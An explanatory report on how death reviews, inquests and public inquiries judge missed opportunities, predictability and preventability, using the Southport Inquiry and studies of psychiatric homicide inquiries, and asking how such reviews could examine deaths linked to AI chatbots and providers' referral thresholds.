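# Investigating whether harms linked to AI systems could have been prevented

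## What death reviews do and how they differ from trials

A death review is an official examination of a death, meant to learn how to prevent similar deaths, not to decide guilt or damages. After a killing within a family, or the death of a child already known to social workers, a panel or a coroner gathers records from the police, doctors and social services. They then ask what each of these knew, what each could have done, and whether the person might have lived if they had done it.

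Reviewers make two separate judgments, whether the harm was predictable and whether it was preventable. A harm was predictable if the risk, judged on what people knew or could have known at the time, was high enough to call for action. It was preventable if a feasible action would have averted it, to a stated degree of probability. Any finding on preventability depends on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if someone had done one thing differently. Reviewers also look for missed opportunities, moments when someone had the information, the power and a reason to act in a way that might have averted the harm, but did not.

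Reviewers know the outcome of the case, which exposes them to hindsight bias (the tendency to think a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was) and outcome bias (the tendency to judge a decision by its result rather than its quality at the time). They also mostly see cases that went wrong. To tell whether a failing is more common where harm occurred, they would need to compare these cases with similar ones that didn't end badly.

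People now ask the same question about AI systems, because chatbot companies hold records of distress and intent that once reached only friends, doctors or the police. In March 2026 a coroner in Winchester, England, heard that a 16-year-old had used OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in the hours before he took his own life. According to a Guardian report reposted by the charity Patient Safety Learning, the coroner voiced concern about AI but felt unable to act on it. In Canada, British Columbia's attorney general said people were shocked by news that the Tumbler Ridge shootings of February 2026 might not have happened if OpenAI had reported the killer to police (Owen, 2026, *B.C. may ‘use the courts’ to sue OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

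A provider is a company that develops an AI system or offers it to users, and in both cases the provider is OpenAI. The attorney general's remark concerns OpenAI's referral threshold, the level of apparent danger at which a provider passes a user's case to police or emergency services.

### Reviews of deaths from domestic abuse

One of the best-known kinds of review in England and Wales was called a "domestic homicide review" until the law changed in September 2026. According to the Home Office's *Key findings from analysis of domestic homicide reviews*, a Community Safety Partnership (a local group of police, council, health and probation services) commissioned one when a person aged 16 or over died, or appeared to have died, from violence, abuse or neglect by a relative or a current or former partner. The Home Office's *Search the domestic homicide review library* (2023) adds members of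 the same household to that list and includes deaths by suicide.

Domestic homicide reviews became "domestic abuse related death reviews" on 15 September 2026, according to Family Law's practitioner notice, *Section 19 of the Victims and Prisoners Act 2024*. The Home Office published its statutory guidance for the older reviews, *Domestic homicide reviews*, in June 2013 and updated it in December 2016. Under the *Victims and Prisoners Act 2024*, the trigger is a death that resulted, or appears to have resulted, from domestic abuse as the Domestic Abuse Act 2021 defines it. That definition expressly covers controlling, coercive and economic abuse, so a suicide after years of control without violence clearly qualifies. The new test is narrower in one respect, because it excludes two lodgers with no family or intimate tie, who came under the old wording. Northern Ireland keeps the older provision.

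These reviews are statutory, but the Act does not itself order one for every such death. It allows the Home Secretary to direct a listed body to hold or take part in a review, and it requires those bodies to have regard to official guidance. The list consists of police chiefs, local authorities, probation providers and various parts of the health service, and includes no technology companies. The Home Secretary can amend the list by order, so a government that wanted AI providers to take part in reviews could add them without a new Act.

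An independent chair leads a panel drawn from local agencies. Each agency searches its own files, builds a chronology of its contacts with the victim and the perpetrator, and writes an account of how its staff acted. Relatives and friends can contribute, and they often know things that no agency recorded. The finished report goes to the Home Secretary and the Domestic Abuse Commissioner, and the Home Office keeps a library of published reports.

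The process can be slow. In a March 2026 parliamentary answer recorded in *Domestic Abuse*, Jess Phillips, then the responsible minister, acknowledged "significant delays" in quality assurance. A new board of three appointees had just replaced the panel that checked the reports, and the Home Office planned to publish updated statutory guidance within months. Phillips also said that the reviews let agencies "treat every death as preventable", a phrase that also appears in the Home Office's *Government response to the 'learning from loss' report*. This working assumption has some value, since a panel that assumes nothing could have helped will not look very hard, but it is a poor guide to how many of the deaths anyone could have prevented.

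Scotland started its own statutory scheme in 2026, under a 2025 Act, to review homicides and suicides linked to domestic abuse. According to the Scottish Government's *Domestic Homicide and Suicide Reviews in Scotland*, a case can enter the scheme through notification or referral, but only if the death occurred on or after 1 April 2026.

### Children, adults at risk, mothers and psychiatric patients

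Other reviews in England differ mainly in what sets them off and who reads the evidence. The table includes inquests for comparison.

| Type | Legal basis | Trigger | Who examines what | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic abuse related death review (England and Wales) | Statute: Domestic Violence, Crime and Victims Act 2004, as amended | Death apparently resulting from domestic abuse | Local panel reads agencies' accounts and hears from family | Report on the single case, usually public |
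| Child death review (England) | Statute: Children Act 2004, as amended | Every death of a child under 18 | Local panel reads health, police and social care records | Local findings and national data |
| Child safeguarding practice review (England) | Statute: Children Act 2004, as amended | Death or serious harm, with known or suspected abuse or neglect, where the case may hold wider lessons | Local safeguarding partners or a national panel read agency records and talk to staff | Report, normally public |
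| Safeguarding adult review (England) | Statute: Care Act 2014 | Death from suspected abuse or neglect of an adult with care needs, with concern about how agencies worked together | Safeguarding adults board gathers agency records and accounts | Findings in the board's annual report, often a full report too |
| Confidential enquiry into maternal deaths (UK) | No statute: national clinical programme | Death in pregnancy or within a year after it | Clinicians read anonymised notes | National report across many deaths |
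| Independent mental health homicide inquiry (England) | No statute: NHS policy | Homicide by a current or recent mental health patient | Independent investigators read clinical records and interview staff | Report on the single case, usually public |
| Inquest (England and Wales) | Statute: Coroners and Justice Act 2009 | Violent or unnatural death, unknown cause, or death in state detention | Coroner, sometimes with a jury, hears witnesses in public | Formal conclusion, sometimes a report on preventing future deaths |

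Child death panels record modifiable factors, which are things that may have contributed to a death and that someone could change to reduce the risk of future deaths. When a panel lists an unsafe sleeping place as a modifiable factor, it claims that safer cots would make such deaths rarer, which it can support from other research, without claiming that this particular baby would have lived in a safer cot.

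The two kinds of child review have a stronger power to get information than the domestic abuse reviews. The local partners who run them can require a person or body to supply relevant information, and can ask a court for an injunction if the holder refuses. The Children Act does not limit that power to public services. The child reviews are probably the best placed of the English panels to obtain records from a chatbot provider, at least from one with a presence in the country.

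In a maternal death enquiry, staff remove the names from the case notes, and specialists from several fields then judge whether better care might have changed the outcome. Because the cases are anonymous, the enquiry publishes patterns across many deaths but no public account of any one of them.

Independent inquiries into mental health homicides are held under policy alone, and their investigators cannot compel witnesses. From 1994, Department of Health guidance required an independent inquiry whenever someone in the care of specialist mental health services killed another person. NHS England later took over responsibility for these inquiries, and its regional teams now consider each case for independent investigation. The inquiries supply much of the evidence on preventability because investigators had detailed clinical records, wrote at length, and often gave an explicit verdict on whether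 staff could have predicted or prevented the killing. Researchers have collected and compared these verdicts.

Outside Britain, the usual form is a standing committee. In the United States, fatality review teams examine deaths of children, deaths from domestic violence and maternal deaths. Most teams work under state statutes, many of which protect their discussions from use in lawsuits. Some work under an executive order or a local agreement. The teams often publish totals and recommendations but not individual cases. Ontario's Domestic Violence Death Review Committee, which dates from 2003, advises the province's chief coroner. In Australia, New South Wales and Queensland wrote their domestic violence review bodies into their coroners' legislation, while Victoria runs its reviews within the Coroners Court.

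### Inquests

An inquest is a coroner's public, fact-finding inquiry into who died, when, where and how. In England and Wales, the coroner or jury decides facts on the balance of probabilities, meaning whether they are more likely than not to be true. By law, the wording of their conclusion must not appear to settle civil liability, or the criminal liability of a named person.

Even so, a coroner can come close to asking whether a death could have been prevented. The question of "how" someone died can include what other people did or failed to do, and the inquiry is wider still where the state may have breached its duty to protect life under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In a case that reached the High Court in 2025, a coroner was investigating the death of a Mr Robinson after contact with police and ambulance crews. According to the judgment on BAILII, he proposed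 to examine their training and procedures and whether any act or omission of theirs had "caused or materially contributed" to the death. A coroner can find that it did without finding anyone negligent.

If an investigation reveals circumstances that create a risk of further deaths, the coroner must also report them to whoever may have the power to act, as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)* explains. The recipient has 56 days to reply in writing, but may reply that it intends to do nothing. The Chief Coroner publishes most reports and responses. A coroner can report a danger that came to light during the investigation even if it played no part in the death being investigated.

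### How trials, lawsuits and company post-mortems differ

A criminal trial decides whether a defendant committed an offence, and the prosecution must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Police can obtain search warrants and courts can summon witnesses, but they use those powers to prove or disprove the charge. A jury in a murder trial does not normally consider whether a hospital should have discharged the defendant, or whether a company should have called the police.

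A civil suit comes closer to a review, since the claimant usually has to show that the defendant's wrongdoing caused the harm. The standard of proof is again more likely than not. The parties can force each other to hand over documents, which is often the strongest tool anyone has for obtaining internal company records. But the court looks only at the defendants the claimant chose to sue, and each side argues its own case. A settlement can also end the case with no findings. Biometric Update's *Calls for chatbot age assurance increase as allegations of self-harm, psychosis grow* reported that claimants filed four suits against OpenAI in California in November 2025, alleging wrongful death and negligence, among other things. If the parties settle, the court may never rule on those allegations.

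A company's post-mortem is an internal inquiry into what went wrong with its product. Within days, its engineers can read the logs, rerun the system and question the staff who saw the warning. They have no access to the user's medical notes or police file and cannot demand them. The company decides what to investigate, what standard of proof to use and what to publish, often while its lawyers prepare for the kind of suit just described.

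Most review panels have no fixed standard of proof either. One panel may write "preventable" when it sees a fair chance of a better outcome, and another only when it is nearly sure. Their advantage is that the same panel can look at the family doctor, the police, the school and, in principle, the chatbot. They also depend on candour, and people tend to talk more freely when the findings will not decide who is liable. That protection is limited when a prosecution is also under way, and the Scottish Government's *Domestic homicide and suicide reviews* mentions a protocol to stop a review from prejudicing criminal proceedings.

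In AI cases, the weak point of death reviews is their limited power to compel evidence. English coroners can order a person to testify or produce documents, but the fine for refusing is at most £1,000, too little to matter much to a large company. Such orders are also hard to enforce abroad. British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, said he could not compel OpenAI, an American firm, to take part in the Tumbler Ridge inquest, though he expected most businesses to cooperate (iNFOnews, *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge*).

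Investigators' access to evidence can depend on luck. In an English case, the coroner wrote in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Leo Barber Prevention of future deaths report* (2025) that police could examine the boy's online activity only because his parents could supply what they believed were his usernames and passwords. Without them, the coroner said, the investigation would have been "frustrated and incomplete". Even a full power to demand records is useless once a company has deleted them, which is why there are preservation notices, legal orders to keep specified data.

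### What counts as an AI incident

None of these reviews has a trigger that mentions AI, so anyone who wanted to review such cases would first have to say which events qualify. The nearest thing to an agreed definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, whose experts and member governments spent more than 18 months on it. As *Name it to tame it*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, sets out, an AI incident is an event, or a series of them, in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" brings about one of four kinds of harm, whether directly or indirectly:

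- injury to people or damage to their health
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which takes in near misses.

A death is easily severe enough to meet the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which is broad enough to include a copyright breach. But the definition also requires that the AI system led to the harm, at least indirectly, and in a disputed death nobody knows whether it did until the review is over. The looser term "AI-involved incident" works better for choosing cases. It means a harm in which an AI system's output, action or failure to act may have played a part, so a panel can review such a case and still conclude that the system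 made no difference.

The OECD has also set out what an incident report should contain. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) cut 88 criteria from four existing schemes to 29, seven of them mandatory. The criteria include the date, the severity of the harm, the people affected and the type of model. A shared format would help governments count incidents and identify systems that are involved repeatedly. The paper gives no guidance on preventive or corrective action after an incident, and the OECD's incident monitor then drew its cases from news coverage. Reporters seldom see a provider's internal logs, so their stories can show that a death followed months of conversation with a chatbot but rarely what the company's staff knew.

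## What counts as a missed opportunity

Once a panel has taken on a case, it looks for moments when someone might have stopped the harm. The record of almost any disaster contains dozens of things that people could have done differently, and it is tempting to call all of them missed opportunities. The term is more useful if it has four conditions. Someone, whether a person or an organisation, missed an opportunity if they

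- had the relevant information, or could have got it with ordinary diligence
- had the power to act on it
- had a duty to act, or did a job in which accepted practice called for action
- could have taken a feasible step with some prospect of averting the harm

and did not take that step.

The Southport Inquiry offers examples of all four. On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old murdered three girls and injured ten other people at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. The government set up the public inquiry under Sir Adrian Fulford, a retired judge. According to 5 Essex Chambers' *Southport Inquiry’s first Report published* (2026), it held its first hearings between July and November 2025 and published its first report on 13 April 2026. As a statutory inquiry, it can compel witnesses and documents, which the panels that review domestic abuse deaths cannot. It may not rule on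 anyone's liability, but by law the chair must not hold back just because readers might infer it. The inquiry refers to the attacker as AR.

### When one condition is missing

In October 2023 the courier Evri delivered a machete to AR's home, although he was too young to buy one. Evri refuses to carry bladed goods, and its data on the parcel showed neither the contents nor the seller. In the Southport Inquiry's *Phase 1 report* (2026), Fulford accepted that Evri had no means of knowing what was inside. The delivery therefore doesn't count as an opportunity that Evri missed.

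Whistl, the firm that arranged the delivery with Evri, had by contrast probably received a list of contents for an earlier shipment from the same seller, and nearly everything on that list was a knife. But the list was stored on Whistl's systems, and staff had no reason to read it in the ordinary course of business. Fulford found neither firm at fault, and no duty or accepted practice called for anyone at Whistl to look at the list. Chatbot providers also store far more than their staff could read, so a panel would have to ask whether any duty or accepted practice called for someone to look at the relevant records.

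A panel has to judge separately, for each action, whether an organisation had the power to take it. Lancashire County Council had no legal power to investigate what AR did online, so it did not miss an opportunity by failing to examine his devices. It could, however, have urged his parents to switch on parental controls, which they never did between 2019 and 2024. Fulford criticised the council's approach as cursory, but doubted that the parents would have taken the advice.

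Sometimes a person has a clear duty and still has nothing useful left to try. A family support worker at the council tried to work with AR from April to September 2023. He refused to see her on most of her visits, and when she managed to ask about his life online, he told her he only used YouTube. Fulford did not think she could realistically have done more.

AR's parents met all four conditions in the week before the attack. They learned that he was collecting weapons and still meant to attack people outside the home, and they could have called the police. Fulford concluded that the police would undoubtedly have arrested him. No professional standard applied to the parents, so Fulford based their duty on what they "morally ought to have done".

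### Errors, breaches and lapses that changed nothing

An error is a mistaken act or judgement, and it need not involve a chance to prevent harm. In May 2020 the local children's mental health service received assessments of AR from a forensic service, which specialises in young people who may be dangerous. Two clinicians saw the assessments, but nobody scanned them into his electronic record. Whoever should have done so had no reason to think that lives might depend on it. The error mattered because later clinicians lacked this information and so had less chance of recognising the danger.

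A breach is a departure from a written rule, whatever its effect. The online shop that sold AR the machete broke its legal obligations, and Fulford recommended a police-led investigation. But AR carried out the attack with a different knife, which he obtained in July 2024. Fulford also used the words "missed opportunity" about a distribution company that failed to notice it was handling knives. He thought more care "may well have prevented this particular machete from being delivered". That was an opportunity to stop a delivery, not necessarily the attack, so a panel needs to say which harm could have been prevented.

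Some lapses probably made no difference. A council social worker visited AR's home in November 2023, he declined to engage, and nobody wrote up the visit until after the attack. Her colleagues would have learned little from prompt notes except that he was refusing help, which the council's family service had already recorded when it closed his case six weeks earlier.

Some chances become visible only when someone combines the records of separate organisations, and these are harder to classify. In December 2019 one of AR's schools referred him to Prevent, the government programme for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism. The school had a log of his internet searches and meant to pass it on, but Prevent never received it. A police sergeant told the inquiry that she would not have closed the referral if she had seen the log, according to The Independent's *Southport killer referral ‘would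 have continued if officer saw internet history’* (2025). This was a missed opportunity because Prevent officers knew that he had been searching for school shootings and, with ordinary diligence, could have got the log by pressing the school for it.

In January 2022, by contrast, AR ordered dangerous materials online during the same weeks in which a council youth worker was reporting general progress. The retailer had the orders and the youth worker had his notes, and neither had any reason to contact the other. The contrast between the two records is alarming, but nobody could read them together at the time. A panel might still recommend some way for retailers to report suspicious orders. It would then be identifying a modifiable factor, without saying that the retailer or the youth worker had missed anything.

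### From separate files to one timeline

Panels usually find missed opportunities in stages, starting from the chronology and account that each agency draws up. The *Multi-Agency Statutory Guidance for the Conduct of Domestic Homicide Reviews* calls these agency accounts "individual management reviews" and the panel's combined account the "overview report". A useful chronology entry gives the date, what happened, what the agency knew then and which document proves it.

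Someone then merges the lists by date. Most chapters of Fulford's report cover a single agency or theme, but he added an overview chronology because readers might otherwise lose track of what was happening at the same time.

The merged timeline can show things that are not obvious from any single agency's file. In December 2019 AR went back to a school that had excluded him, intending to kill a pupil, and attacked another pupil instead. Between 17 December and 4 March, professionals held four meetings about him. The general mental health service for children attended only the first two and the forensic service only the last two, so they never met there to discuss who would assess the risk he posed, which was one of the open questions. *Domestic Abuse Related Death Reviews*, a page in Salford's safeguarding procedures, lists lessons "both within and between agencies" among the aims of a review,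 and lessons between agencies are hard to find without a merged timeline.

A merged timeline also encourages hindsight bias, because its reader knows more than anyone did at the time. To limit this, the panel can note beside each entry who knew the fact and from what date. It should also separate what people had read from what they had only received. AR's last school, Presfield High School, received a full safeguarding file on him in March 2022 but did not open it until after the attack.

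Next, the panel marks the decision points, such as when a referral arrives, a case closes or a meeting ends. Inaction counts too, but it is easy to overlook because nobody records a decision they never took. The social worker's visit in November 2023 was AR's last contact with any social care service, more than eight months before the attack.

Finally, the panel compares each decision with practice at the time. It asks what a competent person in that job would have done with the same information. To answer this, it checks policies, training, professional guidance and the usual practice in similar services. Standing Together's *London DHR Review Report*, an analysis of domestic homicide reviews, describes one group of findings as "implementation gaps", where people understood best practice but did not follow it. These missed opportunities are the easiest to establish because the panel does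 not have to argue about what the standard was.

Investigators must also judge conduct by the standards that applied at the time. In the minutes before he left for the attack, AR searched the social network X for a video of a stabbing. Britain's new rules requiring platforms to check users' ages came into force only in 2025, so X had not broken them. X's age checks in 2024 relied on users giving their true date of birth. Fulford judged these checks against X's own stated commitment to protect young people and found them inadequate. But he said only that enforcing the new law earlier "might" have affected the search, because AR knew how to get round such checks.

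### The incident on the bus

On 17 March 2022 AR, then 15, was due to visit Presfield, which he was about to join, but he went missing. His father called the police, who found him on a bus with a knife. On the way home he told the officers that he had meant to stab someone so that his social media profiles would be deleted, and he mentioned making poison. They returned him to his parents without arresting him. The table shows the incident in the inquiry's merged timeline, starting three days earlier.

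| Date in 2022 | Who | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Council family service | AR seemed calmer and his youth work sessions had ended | Closed his case, although he was about to change schools |
| 17 March | Two probationary constables | The knife, his wish to stab someone and his talk of poison, but very little of his history | Took him home without arresting him |
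| 18 March | Mental health case manager | He had gone missing and wanted to be arrested; he did not mention the knife | Recorded no change in risk |
| 21–22 March | Council safeguarding hub | A high-risk referral from one of the constables | Tried to reach his mother, got no reply and closed the case |
| 21–22 March | Presfield High School | Had a file that covered the knife incident, but had not read it | Left the file unopened |
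| 22 March | Council worker for missing children | Little about the incident | Interviewed AR, who denied having had a weapon |
| 7 April | Psychiatrist | The knife, but not his wish to stab someone or his talk of poison | Asked no questions about it |

AR himself had given the constables enough information. They had the power to arrest him, because carrying a knife in public without good reason is an offence. As for accepted practice, the head of the force acknowledged in her *Statement from Chief Constable Sacha Hatchett, Lancashire Constabulary* that there was an opportunity to arrest him and that the force had not adequately assessed the risk he posed to others. An arrest also had a real prospect of helping. Fulford thought that police would in all probability have then searched AR's home and found evidence of much more serious crimes. The attack was 28 months away, and several further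 steps would have had to go right, but the definition requires only some prospect of success.

So this was a missed opportunity even on what the officers knew that afternoon. Fulford's own reasoning instead assumes knowledge that the constables lacked. He wrote that AR would have been arrested if the agencies had had "a remotely adequate understanding" of his past. Edrich (2025) reported in *Cops who stopped killer were unaware of THREE referrals* that the constables did not know about his three referrals to Prevent. According to The Spectator Australia, an officer had filled in a form earlier that day that dealt only with the risk to AR, not the risk he posed to others.

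The two explanations lead to different remedies. If the constables should have arrested him on what he told them, the force needs to train its officers better. If they needed his history, the force needs to get that history to officers on the street, and the people who ran its information systems are mainly at fault. Fulford leaned towards the second explanation, describing two trainees who were "essentially left to deal with this incident". The evidence supports both, and a panel should record them as separate findings.

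Other people listed in the table also had opportunities, though smaller ones. The psychiatrist knew about the knife and could have asked about it. The worker for missing children had so little information that it is hard to say she missed one.

### A risk that no agency owned

Fulford's "single most important conclusion" was that agencies kept passing the risk to one another and closing their own files. A police community safety team thought Prevent took the lead after a referral. The police repeatedly treated their job as done once they had notified the council's safeguarding hub. The forensic mental health service closed the case without a structured assessment of the danger AR posed to others. Witnesses at the inquiry still gave no consistent answer about who had been in charge.

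Existing arrangements did not fit AR well. Prevent dealt with terrorism, child protection with harm to the child, and the council's family service with problems at home, but AR was a child who was dangerous to other people. Fulford wrote that concerns about him lacked an appropriate "destination". In an *Oral statement to Parliament*, the Home Secretary said that the failure, "because it belonged to everyone, belonged to no-one". Doughty Street Chambers' *Southport Inquiry Phase One Report* describes the gap as a structural void and as more significant than the individual failures, which are familiar from earlier inquiries.

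This gap makes the third condition hard to apply. Each agency could say, often honestly, that dealing with AR's danger to others was someone else's job. But the agencies still had some duties under accepted practice. Fulford found that Prevent should have sent the case to a multi-agency panel on three occasions, based on what its officers should have known. He could criticise those decisions without first deciding who should have been in overall charge.

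According to *Southport Inquiry* (Arrowsmith, 2026), Fulford said when presenting the report that the attack "could have been - and should have been - prevented". The written report gives two separate grounds for this. The attack would not have happened if the parents had reported what they knew in July 2024. It is also "highly likely" that it would not have happened if "appropriate arrangements and reasonable resources" had been in place from December 2019.

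The finding about the parents identifies particular people, a week and a telephone call, whereas the finding about the agencies identifies no actor or moment and depends on a system that did not exist. The finding about the agencies is plausible, given how often AR came to official attention, but it is a judgement on how the state had organised its services rather than a finding of a missed opportunity in the strict sense. Fulford left the design of a better system to the inquiry's second phase. That phase began on 8 July 2026, according to Temple Garden Chambers' *Southport Inquiry Phase 2 Begins* (2026), and is due to report in spring 2027.

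### Following a bad policy correctly

By March 2023, staff at Presfield had not seen AR for ten months. They asked Lancashire Constabulary to check on his welfare. The force declined under a policy called Right Care, Right Person, which leaves many welfare and mental health calls to other services. The next day, the council's safeguarding hub kept his case closed because it did not meet the legal threshold for an investigation and his parents had not consented to receiving help.

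If everyone applied these rules correctly, the person who turned down the welfare check does not meet the third condition, since neither duty nor accepted practice called for a visit. Recording a missed opportunity against that person would be unfair, and it would help little, because the next person in the job would do the same.

The panel should then apply the four conditions to whoever wrote the policy or kept it in force. If they knew that it was turning away cases like this one, and had the authority and a good reason to change it, they missed an opportunity, probably well before March 2023. If they could not have known, the policy is only a modifiable factor.

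Local Government Lawyer's *Southport inquiry finds “fundamental failure” by any organisation or multi agency arrangement* quotes the council's chief executive, Mark Wynn, welcoming Fulford's recognition that the regulatory framework "was not designed for cases like this". This is a reasonable defence of staff who had no discretion, but a weaker defence of an organisation, because an organisation could write rules that require very little of it and so never count as having missed an opportunity. The third condition therefore refers to accepted practice as well as the organisation's own policy.

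Whether staff missed an opportunity also depends on whether the rules allowed exceptions. Fulford wrote that Prevent and the council's social workers sometimes recognised the danger but were "unwilling or unable" to adapt their systems to deal with it. A panel needs to find out which it was. An AI provider's referral threshold can constrain staff in the same way. If an employee correctly applies a threshold that is set too high, the panel should examine the decisions of the people who set it.

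### Many small lapses

In Fulford's view, every agency should have concluded after the December 2019 school attack that AR posed a high risk to others, and nothing in the following years suggested that the danger had diminished. But youth justice staff rated his risk of serious harm as medium in March 2020, apparently unaware that he had admitted meaning to use the knives he carried, and lowered the rating to low that December. In February 2024 a mental health worker wrote "none" on a form that asked about risks to others.

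No single step in that decline looks decisive. Each worker relied on a history that had already lost some information. Jacques (2026), in *‘Fundamental failure’ by police and agencies to assess risk*, quotes Fulford on the "dilution" of information as it passed through successive police referrals, and reports that Fulford found the number of missed opportunities "striking".

A panel that counted every one of these lapses as a missed opportunity would list dozens, and services that deal with many troubled teenagers could probably produce similar lists for boys who never hurt anyone. The panel could instead count none of them, because correcting any single lapse would probably have changed nothing, but its findings would then leave out most of what went wrong.

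It is better to look for points at which someone had several pieces of information at once. One was the meeting of 4 March 2020, attended by social workers, youth justice staff, the forensic mental health service and two of AR's schools. They spent most of the meeting on risk assessments, but nobody considered using a structured tool for judging the risk of violence, although such tools existed. The case moved down to the council's family service. The people at that meeting had the information, the authority and a reason to do more. If a panel cannot find such a point, it should report the lapses as a failure of the system rather than single out one moment or person to represent them all.

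## Predictability and preventability as two separate judgments

A panel that finds a missed opportunity has shown only that someone had some chance of averting the harm. It must still judge whether the risk beforehand was high enough to call for action (predictability) and whether the action would have worked (preventability). The answers can differ, and a harm that nobody could have foreseen may still have been preventable. British inquiries into killings by psychiatric patients help show this because their panels have often given a separate verdict on each question.

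### The four combinations

In *The role of risk assessment in reducing homicides*, Munro and Rumgay (2000) analysed 40 inquiry reports from 1988 to 1997, all but one of the reports they could trace. Their cases include clear examples of three of the four possible combinations of predictability and preventability.

The inquiry into Martin Mursell's care found that his relapse was predictable, "as was the increased risk of violence that accompanied it". His case was also preventable, like most cases in which a panel thought staff should have foreseen the violence.

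The panel that examined Norman Dunn's killing of his mother found it preventable but not predictable. It answered "no, never" to whether anyone could have foreseen that he would be so violent, and "Yes, most definitely" to whether the tragedy could have been prevented. To prevent the attack, staff needed only to notice that he was becoming ill again. Other people had noticed that he was getting worse, but the professionals responsible for him had not. If they had, the panel thought, he would have gone into hospital, treatment would have relieved his symptoms and the attack would never have happened.

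Darren Carr's case was predictable but not preventable. Professionals had recognised the high risk of violence, but the inquiry agreed with them that they had no legal power to step in, because he had no mental disorder that would have allowed them to detain him. Philip McFadden's case was also predictable but not preventable, for a different reason. He showed acute signs of danger in the days before the killing, and when police went to his house to take him to hospital, he killed one of them.

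In a hypothetical case of a death that was neither predictable nor preventable, a man sees his doctor about mild anxiety, keeps every appointment, has never threatened anyone, and one day kills a stranger. Nothing in his history pointed to violence, and his doctor omitted no treatment that might have prevented the killing.

Neither judgment implies the other, because people often have good reasons to take a preventive step without foreseeing the harm. A psychiatric team should treat a relapse because the patient is ill, and the treatment may prevent a killing that nobody imagined. Similarly, *Judgments of predictability, preventability and causation of mental health homicides in England* (Deshpande, Sinclair and Baldwin, 2025) describes a general consensus that clinicians cannot predict which individuals will die by suicide. Population-wide measures are still worthwhile, and the most effective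 restrict access to the means of harm.

### What panels mean by "preventable"

Under the usual test, a homicide was preventable if professionals had the knowledge, the legal means and the opportunity to stop it. "Legal means" covers powers such as detention under the Mental Health Act, and "opportunity" means a chance to use them in time. Niche, a consultancy that investigates homicides for the health service, used this test in *What safety lessons can we learn?* (2015). It cited Munro and Rumgay as the source, though their paper does not contain this wording.

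"Knowledge" is the difficult part, because the test does not specify whether staff had to know that the patient was ill again, that he was dangerous, or that he was about to kill. It also does not specify whether they had to know this already or only had to be able to find out. The professionals caring for Dunn had not noticed that he was deteriorating, so his mother's death meets the test only if "knowledge" includes what competent staff would have noticed.

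Deshpande and colleagues found that later panels tended to read the word narrowly. They seemed to require that staff knew what the patient was thinking, had been doing or intended. This reading makes preventability depend on predictability, so a death like that of Dunn's mother can no longer count as preventable.

The test can also be too broad. In McFadden's case the authorities knew about the danger, could lawfully take him to hospital and sent officers to do it. All three conditions held, but it would be odd to call the officer's death preventable on that basis. To address this, one panel also required that professionals had failed to take steps to stop the violence. Even then, a panel can judge violence preventable without asking whether those steps would have worked.

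Two panels used a stricter test that does address this. They required actions that staff should have taken but did not, and that "could in all probability have made a difference to the outcome". Both added that finding missed opportunities was not enough, since someone could always have done something better. One panel called the test "a significant legal threshold" but did not say which legal threshold it meant.

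This test is stricter about whether the action would have worked, but it is not always harder to meet. Dunn's panel was so sure of the effect of hospital treatment that his mother's death would probably meet this test, even though it fails one based on what staff actually knew. Two careful panels could therefore agree on every fact and still reach opposite verdicts if they used different tests.

### The verdicts in two periods

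Munro and Rumgay found that panels judged 11 of the 40 homicides predictable (27.5%) and 26 preventable (65%). Twenty-four of the patients had a history of violence or serious risk factors for it, but panels saw evidence of high risk at the time of the killing in only eight of those cases. In three other cases, the warning signs appeared only in the last few days.

Munro and Rumgay concluded that better risk assessment might have prevented nine deaths at most, whereas better psychiatric care could have prevented 17 others, whether or not the patient seemed dangerous. They accepted the panels' judgments without reassessing them, but warned that these might be wrong.

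Deshpande and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They started with 189 reports that NHS England, which runs the health service in England, published between 2010 and 2023. They removed a duplicate and 26 documents that were not full homicide investigations, which left 162 inquiries into the deaths of 168 people.

Of these 162 inquiries, 130 commented on predictability or preventability. Only eight of the 130 defined the two terms, and none made clear what standard of proof the panel had applied. In 105 inquiries the panel gave a firm view on both questions, and in the other 25 it answered "maybe" to at least one. The table compares these results with the older ones, and its last column counts each "maybe" as a yes.

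| Verdict | Munro and Rumgay: 40 inquiries | Deshpande and colleagues: 105 with firm verdicts | Deshpande and colleagues: all 130 that commented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable and preventable | 9 | 4 | 10 |
| Preventable only | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Predictable only | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Neither | 12 | 86 | 86 |

Where panels reached a firm verdict, they judged 82% of homicides neither predictable nor preventable. That figure is accurate but a little misleading, because it leaves out the 25 cases in which the panel was unsure. In 17 of those, the panel ruled out predictability but thought the death might have been preventable. With the uncertain verdicts included, the share judged neither predictable nor preventable falls to 66%.

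In all three columns, homicides judged preventable but not predictable outnumber those judged both by about two or three to one. When panels think that services could have prevented a killing, they usually mean by treating the illness better. In the later reports, they mentioned more assertive treatment, such as the antipsychotic clozapine, admission to hospital, or an order requiring the patient to accept treatment in the community.

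Some of the reasoning behind the verdicts was poor. One report stated that the killing was "not predictable and therefore not preventable", which is the mistake shown by the Dunn case. Another panel noted that the killer had failed at trial to establish diminished responsibility, a partial defence to murder based on mental disorder, and took this as proof that doctors could not have detained him beforehand. But a jury considers the defendant's responsibility at the moment of the killing, while doctors considering detention look at whether a patient's disorder calls for hospital care, so someone could fail to establish the defence and still have met the test for detention.

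Panels also differed over which event the staff should have predicted. Some that answered "neither" added that further violence by the patient was predictable, but the homicide was not. If they had asked about serious violence, they would have reached a different verdict on the same evidence.

### Why "preventable" became a rarer verdict

The share of homicides that panels called preventable fell from 65% in the older reports to 28% of the newer ones that commented, even with every "maybe" included. As a share of all 162 inquiries, the newer figure is 23%. This is the fairer comparison, because Munro and Rumgay treated reports with no clear comment as "not judged preventable". They also counted tentative findings as preventable, citing the inquiry into Kenneth Grey, whose panel was convinced only that certain steps "might have prevented" him from killing his mother. Differences in counting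 therefore do not explain the fall.

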